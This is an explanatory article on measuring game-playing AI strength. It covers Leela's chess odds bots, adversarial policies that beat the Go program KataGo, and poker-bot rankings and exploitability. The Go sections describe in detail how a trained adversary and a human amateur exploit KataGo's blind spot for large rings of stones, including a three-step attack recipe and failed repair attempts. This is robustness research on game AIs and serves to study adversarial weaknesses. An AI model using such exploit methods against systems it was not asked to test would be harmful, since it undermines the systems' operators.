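The other handicaps had even fewer games. Leela won both games at knight odds, one of them against the top-rated player. With two knights missing, it won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of only 1743, which the project itself attributes to underrated players aged 12 and 13. The project estimates that in slow chess Leela would be evenly matched with players rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. The rook-odds estimate is 80 points above the rating Leela achieved against the whole field, so it already includes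 a correction for the juniors.

The time limit affected the result far more than these corrections do. In online blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the rook-odds bot had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. That is almost 600 points above its result in Jerusalem, and the project estimates that the usual difference between blitz and slow chess in human play is around 500 points.

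### Opponents who choose the bot, and learn it

Online games are far more plentiful, and the odds bots passed one million games in December 2025. But people choose when to play and when to stop, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* lists several ways this could make the bots look stronger than they are. Once people start to win regularly, they leave or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay because they find it interesting. Many copy the bot's fast pace and play worse than usual. The games are unrated, so players may also resign early and ask for another. One person with more than a thousand games produced a visible spike in the results for an entire rating band.

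The selection can also work against the bot, because the players who stay get to know it. Leela's odds bots are fitted to a typical human opponent and don't adapt to the individual. In 2025, Blass asked in the thread *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way* whether the bots adjust to the time limit. Another member quoted a comment under Kaufman's name saying that they don't account for the clock or the opponent and assume one level of play for each handicap. Kaufman then wrote that separate networks for each time limit were possible in theory but not worth the effort.

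Adapting to individual opponents looks feasible too. Carlson notes that a recent member of the Maia family can model a particular person's moves from about 20 games. A bot could use such a model to steer towards positions that person handles badly. For now, only the humans adapt. Kaufman described a grandmaster, playing as "Mikulas", who lost his first five blitz games against the queen-odds bot. After hundreds of games he was ahead, and he then scored nearly even when he had less time on his clock. A rating for the bot based on his first five games would be far higher than one based on his later games.

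## How amateurs beat a Go program that beats professionals

People who beat Leela's chess odds bots start the game with extra material. In Go, people have beaten programs that professionals can't match in an even game, and one amateur won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

These games are part of the clearest known cycle of wins between people and machines. The Go program KataGo beats professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a second program that wins most of its games against KataGo but loses to novices.

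In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last of them.

### How strong KataGo is

David Wu published the Go program KataGo in 2019. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that tries out sequences of those moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move, and more visits make the program stronger. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, following the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero.

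The claim that KataGo beats professionals rests largely on indirect evidence. An older program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and KataGo beat ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues added up the rating gaps from these results and estimated KataGo's rating at about 4500 with 512 visits per move, when the top-rated person's was 3845.

That sum assumes ratings are additive, which their own experiment later contradicted. It can also be off by hundreds of points. When they rated a copy of AlphaZero through chains of other programs, they got 3174, 3419 or 3813, depending on where the chain started. Still, a lead of over 600 points leaves plenty of room for error, and KataGo gets stronger with more than 512 visits.

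### Training an opponent for KataGo alone

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of the strongest KataGo network they could rate confidently and trained a much smaller network, which they call the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one advantage was access to KataGo's network, which it could run on any position. During its search, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies.

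An untrained network almost never beats a strong one, so it has few wins to learn from. The researchers so started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version whenever it was winning more than half its games. Once it reached the full-strength network, they gradually increased KataGo's search, requiring a 75% win rate before each increase.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and human players then agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them. The computer rules in these games left some hopeless stones on the board, and KataGo got no points for the territory around them. The adversary scattered such stones through KataGo's territory and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, because KataGo passed too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy by forbidding early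 passes, then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

The second adversary won by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. That figure is probably an overestimate, because the researchers used a lower bound for KataGo's computing power.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best people, but the adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games against it (95.7%). When KataGo didn't have the passing patch, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, this puts KataGo's exploitability at about 0.95 or more, close to the value of 1 for a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors.

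The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout, and it also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. With only 50 games, the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%.

### Why a ring of stones fools KataGo

A *cyclic group* is a group of stones that forms a closed loop, usually around an enemy group. The loop can look safe because it controls so much of the board, but the opponent can still capture it by surrounding it from outside and filling its liberties.

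In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began building a small group that looked dead, and KataGo's stones formed a ring around it. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move at any time until move 189. According to the team's Go expert, even a player with a few months' experience might have found one. In games like this, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before.

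Wu offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post about the result. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to carry a running total from stone to stone, adding new liberties to it.

Suppose a wall of stones has four stretches with two liberties each. The running total goes 2, 4, 6, 8 and correctly stops at the end of the wall. If the last stretch connects back to the first, the count continues around the ring to 10, 12 and beyond, so a ring that is about to run out of liberties can appear to have plenty. According to Wu, small rings don't cause this problem because they are common and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

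The post's author doubted that this was the full explanation, because KataGo handles simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo evaluated them correctly. Wang and colleagues found the same thing in a position from a real game. Changing the colour of one stone broke the ring and dramatically changed the evaluations of many KataGo versions, although the best next move and the player in the lead stayed the same.

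These tests are strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error. They don't show that the network counts liberties the way Wu described, and he put his confidence in the general explanation at just over 70%. He also estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt probably arise in fewer than one in 1,000 natural games. A network that learned to count their liberties correctly would therefore have won hardly any more games in training.

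Extra search only partly makes up for the error. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But the fully trained adversary had learned to set up captures further in advance. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

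### A novice beats the adversary, and an expert beats KataGo

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, played the adversary once with each colour and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary then played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, also a novice's level.

No rating can describe a player like this adversary. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, or over 5100 on a scale where the best person has 3845. It won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, a program it hadn't trained against. A member of the team pointed out under the forum post that anyone who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked person would be among the top 250 players.

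The adversary's losses to people prove less than they seem to, however, because its search used KataGo's network to predict even a person's moves. It therefore kept setting traps that only KataGo would fall into. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary often did badly even against other versions of KataGo. That evidence is indirect, though, since it shows that the adversary's tricks are narrow without showing how well the adversary would play if it could predict people's moves.

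So the cycle holds for the players as tested, but the adversary might do better against people if it had a suitable model of them. The KGS ranking has the same weakness, because the adversary predicted those opponents' moves in the same way.

This problem doesn't apply to the games of Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, because he beat the Go programs himself. He studied records of the adversary's games, then played without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had no part in. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

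Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A professional with that advantage would win almost every game against any human or machine.

The forum post gives a recipe for the attack:

1. Build a small group inside the program's territory, with just enough space to survive.
2. Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the program's stones in turn.
3. Fill the liberties of the ring while the program plays elsewhere.

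Most people still couldn't do this, because they would have to play the rest of the game well enough to keep it close. According to the post, Pelrine was about amateur 6 dan when he was active, roughly comparable to an international master in chess.

Pelrine adapted to a new opponent better than the adversary did. He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero, another Go program, which used 4,096 visits per move. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits in those games. The difference in search could explain part of the gap, but Pelrine had learned the general idea of the attack, whereas the adversary kept predicting KataGo's moves even when playing Leela Zero.

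Pelrine's wins suggest another cycle, in which he beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would presumably beat him. The last step is inferred from his rank, not from actual games. Professionals could end the cycle by learning the method he used against KataGo.

### Whether KataGo is superhuman

Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture predicts that cycles become rarer near perfect play. Wang and colleagues say their result challenges this, because they found a clear cycle involving one of the strongest Go programs in the world.

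The result doesn't refute the prediction. KataGo may be far above people and still far from perfect play, in which case it hasn't reached the narrow top. The picture also concerns how common cycles are, which one adversary can't establish. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo in the years since its release, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the ring weakness, as one would expect if such cycles are rare. But their rarity gives little protection against an opponent who can run a million training games to look for one.

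The forum post argues that if strong amateurs can beat the best Go programs, those programs are probably not superhuman. One commenter objected that the amateurs were using a strategy that a computer had found through a great deal of computation. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that the score of a match doesn't depend on where a player's knowledge came from. The commenter, not fully persuaded, answered that someone who had consulted a simulation of Magnus Carlsen millions of times would have a doubtful claim to have beaten Carlsen.

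The author also argued that a weak player couldn't exploit Carlsen's flaws even after finding them, because exploiting any consistent weakness in his play would probably take another top grandmaster. However, a program that otherwise plays like a novice can exploit KataGo's weakness.

In the thread, Wu discussed the cause of the error but not the word "superhuman". He discussed the word in July 2024, in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, where he called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who helped lead the research, said his team had started to say "typically superhuman".

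Both phrases fit KataGo's ordinary games, but its average result would fall if more of its opponents learned Pelrine's recipe.

### Three attempted repairs

Some of the same researchers then tested whether anyone could fix the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) call a program *human robust* if no opponent can lead it into a game-losing blunder that a person would not make. They also wanted attacks to take a lot of computation to find, and extra search to defend against them efficiently.

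Whether a program meets the human-robust standard depends on the kinds of mistakes it makes, not on how often it wins. A program could win 99.9% of its games and still fail if it lost the rest through blunders that people avoid. The standard is also one-sided, because it doesn't require people to avoid the mistakes that KataGo would never make.

Wu had begun the first repair in December 2022. He picked out positions with rings and had KataGo start some of its training games from them, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network limited to 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

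Tseng and colleagues repeated the experiment on later networks. Further training raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to as much as 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. The new attack differed only slightly from the old one.

They also found an attack that needs no ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for each move the rule forbids.

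For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. Given a moderate amount of search, the final version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries. A commenter on the forum post had predicted that the program would instead learn to avoid rings in one corner, then forget this as it learned about the next. The final version still lost to new kinds of ring, although a person would find them no harder to deal with than the old ones.

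The third repair replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design in which information can pass directly between distant points on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained the new program from scratch on its own games, and it won two of three games against professionals. It then lost 78% of its games to an adversary that they had retrained against it, and 2.5% to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The weakness persisted without convolution, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect training by self-play, which does little to make a program explore positions that it rarely creates itself.

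The table shows how well adversaries did against each defence. The amount of search strongly affects the results, so the percentages are not directly comparable between rows.

| Defending program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
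| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same new ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds, for example, an adversary that won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits lost most of them when it used 4,096. But none of the three programs met the human-robust standard, and a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

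In the nine-round experiment, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to defend against known ones. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks, or if it learned to generalise better from each one.

The newest KataGo network in the tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well the networks of 2025 and 2026 would resist attack. Newly trained adversaries won at least about half their games against the networks of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, all of which had been trained on ring positions. Unless KataGo's training has changed substantially since then, its later networks probably have similar weaknesses.

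## Poker programs and two ways of naming a winner

KataGo beats nearly all ordinary opponents but loses nearly every game to one trained against it, so its rank depends on which result counts. Poker researchers have had to make this choice openly. The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 with five teams and two tournaments, "bankroll" and "series", which Littman and Zinkevich describe in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*. The competition later settled on two rules that often produce different winners.

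### What safe play costs

The main game was two-player Texas hold'em. Before each hand, one player puts a bet called the big blind into the pot, and the other puts in half as much, the small blind. Each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards appear face up in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise it. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

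Researchers usually report results in milliblinds per hand, where 10 milliblinds per hand equal 1 bb/100. A player who folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds per hand on average, and a professional hopes to win about 50.

The most successful programs approximate an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average but which can win less from a weak player than the best reply to that player would. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) reports what an equilibrium strategy earns from several weak players in Kuhn poker, a toy game with one card per player and a three-card deck of jack, queen and king. One weak player folds to every bet. The best reply is to bet every time, which wins 1 chip a hand, but the equilibrium strategy often checks its weaker cards and earns only 0.14. Another bets or calls with the king and gives up with everything else. The best reply wins 0.25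 chips a hand from this player, and the equilibrium strategy wins nothing.

### Total bankroll and instant run-off

Under the total bankroll rule, every program plays every other, and the one with the highest average winnings across all its matches comes first. Under the instant run-off rule, the organisers remove the program with the lowest average, recalculate the averages using only matches among the remaining programs, and repeat until one is left. Money won from a weak program therefore stops counting once that program is out.

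The 2008 no-limit event had only four programs, so it is easy to follow. The table uses the results in *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary*. Each row shows what that program won, in small bets per hand (in limit hold'em, a small bet equals the big blind).

| | Hyperborean | BluffBot | Tartanian2 | Ballarat | Average, all four | Average without Ballarat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
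| Hyperborean | – | +0.11 | +0.63 | +2.13 | +0.95 | +0.37 |
| BluffBot | −0.11 | – | +0.61 | +2.57 | +1.02 | +0.25 |
| Tartanian2 | −0.63 | −0.61 | – | +5.37 | +1.38 | −0.62 |
| Ballarat | −2.13 | −2.57 | −5.37 | – | −3.36 | out |

Tartanian2 has the best average, almost entirely because of its winnings against Ballarat. After Ballarat is eliminated, Tartanian2 has the worst average and is the next to go out. Hyperborean then beats BluffBot by 0.11, with a margin of error of 0.05. The run-off therefore reverses the order of the top three.

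These results have the same pattern as those of the invented trio M, H and W. There is no cycle, and the run-off order agrees with who beats whom, but the margins aren't additive. If Tartanian2 and Hyperborean played only each other and Ballarat, Tartanian2 would earn more than Hyperborean whenever each played more than about 28% of its hands against Ballarat.

The limit event in *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) shows the same effect in a larger field. GS4-Beta won the most money, 0.201 small bets a hand, although it lost to four of its eight opponents. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium beat all eight but came third on money, with 0.181. GS4-Beta lost no match by more than 0.036, and it won about 0.7 from each of the two weakest programs, while Hyperborean08-Equilibrium won about 0.5 from each. One of Hyperborean08-Equilibrium's eight wins was by 0.002 with a margin of error of 0.014,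 so its perfect record is slightly less impressive than it looks.

A run-off can't resolve a cycle fairly. The University of Alberta's *AAAI Computer Poker Championship* (2006) records a cycle in which BluffBot won 0.53 small bets a hand from Monash, Monash won 1.17 from Teddy, and Teddy won 0.19 from BluffBot. A run-off on those results would remove Teddy first, so BluffBot's loss to Teddy would no longer count and BluffBot would finish second overall. The University of Alberta's own program beat all three, so the cycle didn't affect first place.

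Here are the winners under each rule in several later events.

| Event | Total bankroll | Instant run-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010, limit | PULPO | Rockhopper |
| 2010, no-limit | Tartanian4 | Hyperborean |
| 2012, limit | Slumbot | Slumbot |
| 2012, no-limit | Little.Rock | Hyperborean |
| 2016, no-limit | Baby Tartanian8 | Baby Tartanian8 |
| 2017, no-limit | Intermission | Intermission |

The University of Alberta's list (2010) shows that some teams prepared a separate program for each rule. For example, Carnegie Mellon University's Tartanian4-TBR won the no-limit bankroll event, and its Tartanian4-IRO came third in the run-off. The winners under the two rules can therefore differ partly because teams entered different programs.

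A member of the Alberta team explains the 2012 results in IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*. Hyperborean never lost a no-limit match, but its design didn't let it exploit opponents' weaknesses, and Little.Rock finished with more money by taking a lot of chips from weak entries. In limit, Slumbot won both events with an approximate equilibrium strategy. The writer suspects that many other limit programs were also close to equilibrium. If so, there was little money for an exploiting program to win, and the two rules would probably name the same winner.

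Some of these rankings are also fragile. In 2014, the top three no-limit programs did not differ by a statistically significant margin under either rule, according to the University of Alberta. In 2016, the organisers first placed Baby Tartanian8 third in the run-off, according to UC San Diego's *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, then admitted that the extra matches between the leaders had all used the same sequence of cards, which left an effective sample size of about two. New matches put Baby Tartanian8 first.

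### PokerBot5, Slumbot and ASHE in 2017

Thirteen programs played in the 2017 no-limit event. The table shows results for five of them from Waugh (2017), *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, in milliblinds per hand with 95% margins of error. The run-off score is a program's average result against only the programs that finished above it, so a lower-placed program can have the better score.

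| Program | Bankroll place | Bankroll score | Run-off place | Run-off score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intermission | 1 | 330 ± 11 | 1 | – |
| PokerBot5 | 2 | 327 ± 11 | 5 | −209 ± 11 |
| Feste | 3 | 305 ± 11 | 2 | −35 ± 9 |
| ASHE | 6 | 139 ± 11 | 8 | −198 ± 14 |
| Slumbot | 7 | 34 ± 13 | 6 | −107 ± 13 |

PokerBot5 nearly won the bankroll event, finishing so close to Intermission that Waugh had only a little over 65% confidence in their order. Yet it lost an average of 209 milliblinds a hand to the four programs above it in the run-off, about four times what a professional hopes to win. It averaged a win of 327 a hand over the whole field, so it must have won roughly 600 a hand from the other eight programs.

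ASHE and Slumbot swap order for the same reason. ASHE is presumably Xun Li and Risto Miikkulainen's program of that name, which uses neural networks trained by simulated evolution to respond to an opponent's habits. By the same arithmetic, ASHE won about 610 milliblinds a hand from the five programs below it in the run-off, while Slumbot won about 135 from the seven below it. The two groups of opponents aren't identical, but the difference is large.

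These estimates assume that the same program played in both events. RobotShark and Hugh seem to have had two versions each, because their names have different suffixes in the two lists. PokerBot5, Slumbot and ASHE have the same name in both, which suggests a single program each, but Waugh doesn't confirm this, and a team could have changed its program without renaming it.

### Exploitability as a third ranking

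Under both rules, the winner depends on which programs enter, but a program's exploitability does not, because it measures how much the best possible counter-strategy would win against that program, whether or not anyone plays it.

Calculating it exactly is hard even in limit hold'em, which has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states. A computer that examined three billion states a second would need ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced this to just over a day on 72 processors. They organised the search by the bets and shared cards, which everyone can see. This let them look up the opponent's strategy once for each public situation and reuse it for every private hand the exploiting player might hold, of which there are up to 1,326. They also merged situations that differ only in the names of the suits, which made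 the search about 21 times smaller.

They applied the method to programs from the 2010 competition. Results are in milliblinds per hand.

| Program | Place in 2010 | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean-IRO | 3rd, run-off | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean-TBR | 2nd, bankroll | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | 2nd, run-off | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 1st, run-off | – | 300 |
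| PULPO | 1st, bankroll | −9 ± 2 | 399 |

The top three programs in the run-off are in reverse order when ranked by exploitability. All five programs played within 9 milliblinds of Rockhopper, but PULPO, the most exploitable, could lose almost three times as much as the least exploitable. PULPO also won the most money in the competition. Johanson and colleagues explain that it never randomises between actions, which makes it easier to exploit but helps it against weak players.

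They also doubt that a real opponent could win these amounts without knowing the program's whole strategy beforehand. Rockhopper's exploitability of 300 milliblinds is therefore a measure of what it could lose to a fully informed opponent, while the tournament measured its results against uninformed ones.

### Local best response

No-limit hold'em can have over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for the exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore introduced *local best response*, a method that finds a minimum for a program's exploitability. It plays ordinary hands against the program, but it can look up how likely the program is to take each action with each possible hand. It works as follows:

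1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of private cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, multiply the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would take that action with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. When it is the method's turn, calculate its chance of winning if both players just check or call until the end, and use this to value a call.
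4. For each bet size under consideration, calculate how often the program would fold, which hands it would keep, and the chance of beating those hands.
5. Choose the action with the highest expected winnings, or fold if none is above zero.
6. Repeat over many hands and average the winnings.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the method has a 40% chance of winning it at the end. Checking is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 chips. If it bets 100, the program folds 60% of its hands, and the method beats the remaining hands 25% of the time. Winning a called bet brings in 200 chips and losing one costs 100, so the bet is worth

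0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100) = 50 chips

and the method bets. It looks only one action ahead and ignores any later betting, so it usually misses some of the available profit. But since it plays by the rules, it can't win more on average than the best possible counter-strategy would, and its winnings are a valid minimum.

Lisý and Bowling tested two older versions of Hyperborean, along with Slumbot and Act1, second and third in the 2016 run-off. They did not test the 2016 winner. With its best settings, local best response won more than 3,000 milliblinds a hand from each of the four programs, which would have lost only 750 by folding every hand. Even when the method could only fold or call, it won 522 a hand from Slumbot and 407 from Act1.

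Most of this weakness came from how the programs simplified the game. Their developers grouped similar hands and limited the bet sizes to make the game small enough to solve. The programs then played an approximate equilibrium of the simplified game. An opponent who distinguishes between hands that a program treats as the same can win money by exploiting the difference.

A program that distinguishes every hand can still be exploited if it simplifies the betting. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program of this kind, whose strategy covered only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. Local best response lost to it when restricted to those two sizes, but won 2,403 milliblinds a hand when allowed to use others.

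The comparison between Slumbot and Act1 is the no-limit counterpart of the 2010 limit results. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that the two were within 20 milliblinds of each other head to head, but that Act1 was 1,300 less exploitable by this measure. That gap varies with the method's settings, from about 1,400 when it can bet only the pot or all-in to about 460 when it can choose among 56 bet sizes. Act1 is less exploitable either way, but the method gives only a minimum for each program's exploitability, and a better one might find a larger flaw in Act1.

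DeepStack, the program that Moravčík and colleagues built, recalculates its strategy at each decision instead of looking it up in a simplified game solved beforehand. Under four different settings, local best response lost between 383 and 775 milliblinds a hand to DeepStack.

That is a huge improvement on the earlier programs, but it doesn't mean that DeepStack's exploitability is zero, because local best response can lose to a program that a perfect opponent would beat. When restricted to two bet sizes, it lost 536 milliblinds a hand to the program that planned for only those sizes, yet an exact calculation showed that a perfect opponent with the same restriction would win 90 milliblinds a hand. Moravčík and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated search might find flaws in DeepStack.

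In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues tried to improve the search by training a new opponent against each fixed program, much as Wang and colleagues later did against KataGo. In a hold'em test against a player who chose actions at random, the trained opponent found 99% of the true exploitability and local best response found 65%. Against a player who always called, however, local best response found 99% and the trained opponent found 69%, so neither method is reliable enough to replace the other.

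Exploitability can also mislead as a ranking. In an example from Timbers and colleagues, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Similarly, we can infer almost nothing from KataGo's exploitability of about 0.95 about how it does against anyone who doesn't know the ring attack. Timbers and colleagues suggest also reporting how much training it takes to find a winning counter-strategy.

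### The trade-off between profit and safety

Against an opponent who always plays rock, constant paper wins 1 point a game but risks losing 1 if the opponent changes strategy, while the equilibrium mix breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third wins an average of 0.67 points a game against constant rock and loses at most 0.33 on average against any other strategy. Switching from this mix to constant paper adds 0.33 points to the average profit but 0.67 to the possible loss.

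A player can often make a good deal of money from a weak opponent at moderate risk. Bard (2016), in *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems*, studies poker programs that try to balance profit against risk. One technique, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows an observed pattern with some fixed probability and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the program most. A higher probability produces a more profitable but riskier strategy. Bard argues that some risk is worth accepting because planning for the worst case is a poor choice when the actual opponents are nowhere near it.

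The trade-off is strict only for a program that is already as safe as it can be. Real programs aren't, and some changes can improve both sides at once. To do better against weak players, the Alberta team had trained aggressive strategies as if winning a pot paid slightly more than it really did. Johanson and colleagues were surprised to find that these strategies were also slightly less exploitable, at 227 milliblinds a hand against 235 for the unchanged one. They suggest that the extra aggression may have hidden some of the errors caused by simplifying the game.

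A program that adapts could, in principle, do better than any fixed compromise by playing safely against a stranger and taking risks only after detecting a weakness. Ganzfried and Sandholm follow this idea in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*. Their program starts with a model in which the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, updates the model as it observes the opponent's actions, and continually recalculates its best reply.

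In practice, poker programs have had difficulty winning more by adapting to their opponents. The Alberta team's 2012 limit program generated new strategies during the bankroll event and won more from a few opponents, but it finished fourth, and IEEE Spectrum's contributor judged that its ordinary equilibrium strategy would have done better in many cases. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) still describes the success of such methods as quite limited. Each hand reveals little about an opponent, because players who fold don't show their cards, and a program that adapts to a wrong guess can do worse than if it hadn't adapted.

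### AlphaExploitem's memory of past hands

The AlphaExploitem experiments test adaptation under more controlled conditions. They use Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, which has six cards, two betting rounds and one shared card. In games this small, researchers can calculate both an equilibrium strategy and the most anyone could win from a given opponent.

AlphaExploitem is a neural network with a separate component that condenses each earlier hand against the same opponent into a short summary, then looks for patterns across the summaries. Earlier adaptive players, including those of Li and Miikkulainen, relied on statistics that people had chosen, whereas AlphaExploitem works from the record of actions and revealed cards. Murgoci and colleagues trained it against strong versions of itself, a wider set of its past versions, and a group of deliberately weak players. One of the weak Leduc players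 raises 95% of the time, and another folds 95% of the time when it can.

To measure what memory contributed, they ran the same trained network with and without access to past hands. The table shows average winnings in Leduc, in big blinds per hand. The last row shows the average of the maximum possible winnings against each opponent.

| | 8 weak players used in training | 12 new weak players |
| --- | --- | --- |
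| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without memory | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem with memory | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best possible counter-strategy | 1.53 | 1.92 |

Memory roughly doubled the winnings, and it helped just as much against new opponents as against familiar ones. AlphaExploitem won about 72% of the maximum possible against familiar opponents and 60% against new ones. These results are impressive because the maximum assumes complete knowledge of the opponent from the first hand.

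The network without memory isn't a perfect control because it had trained with memory, and removing the memory might have made it play worse than a network that never had any. But a separate network trained without memory, and only against strong versions of itself, also won about 0.5 from the familiar group. Most of the gain therefore seems real, though some of the second network's disadvantage could come from not having trained against weak players.

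In Kuhn poker, memory raised winnings from 0.09 to 0.38 against familiar opponents and from 0.03 to 0.10 against new ones. The new opponents were harder to exploit, and one played almost at equilibrium.

Murgoci and colleagues also tested AlphaExploitem against a fixed equilibrium strategy in Leduc, and it lost only slightly. They conclude that it learned to exploit weak players without becoming weak itself.

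This test can't establish that AlphaExploitem is safe. An equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit mistakes, and many exploitable players break even against it. In rock-paper-scissors, every player does. The same paper contains two examples from Kuhn poker, a player who bets only with the king and a "maniac" who also bluffs with every jack. Both break even against the equilibrium strategy but lose 0.25 chips a hand to the best counter-strategy.

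AlphaExploitem's memory also gives opponents something to manipulate. An opponent could fold too often in a long series of small pots, so that AlphaExploitem learns to bluff more, and then start calling when the pots are large. Training against past versions that also had memory may have taught AlphaExploitem some caution. However, nearly all the weak players in the tests follow one fixed strategy. The exception, in Kuhn poker, switches between two styles every 50 hands, regardless of what AlphaExploitem does.

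AlphaExploitem shows that a program can win much more from weak players while giving up little against an equilibrium strategy. But Murgoci and colleagues don't report the program's exploitability, so their results don't show that it avoids the trade-off. Measuring exploitability would require an opponent that plans across many hands and can set up false patterns. A natural way to look for one would be to use Timbers and colleagues' approach of training an opponent against the fixed program.

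## Poker against professionals and language models

The Annual Computer Poker Competition could only compare programs with each other. To call a program "superhuman", its developers need professionals willing to play thousands of hands against it. According to Facebook AI (2019), which helped build the poker program Pluribus, the word usually means that a program beats human opponents in the long run, "including elite human professionals".

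A program could meet this definition and still win less than a professional would at a table with weak players. Hyperborean beat Tartanian2 in 2008 but earned less than Tartanian2 did over the whole field.

### Claudico's disputed tie

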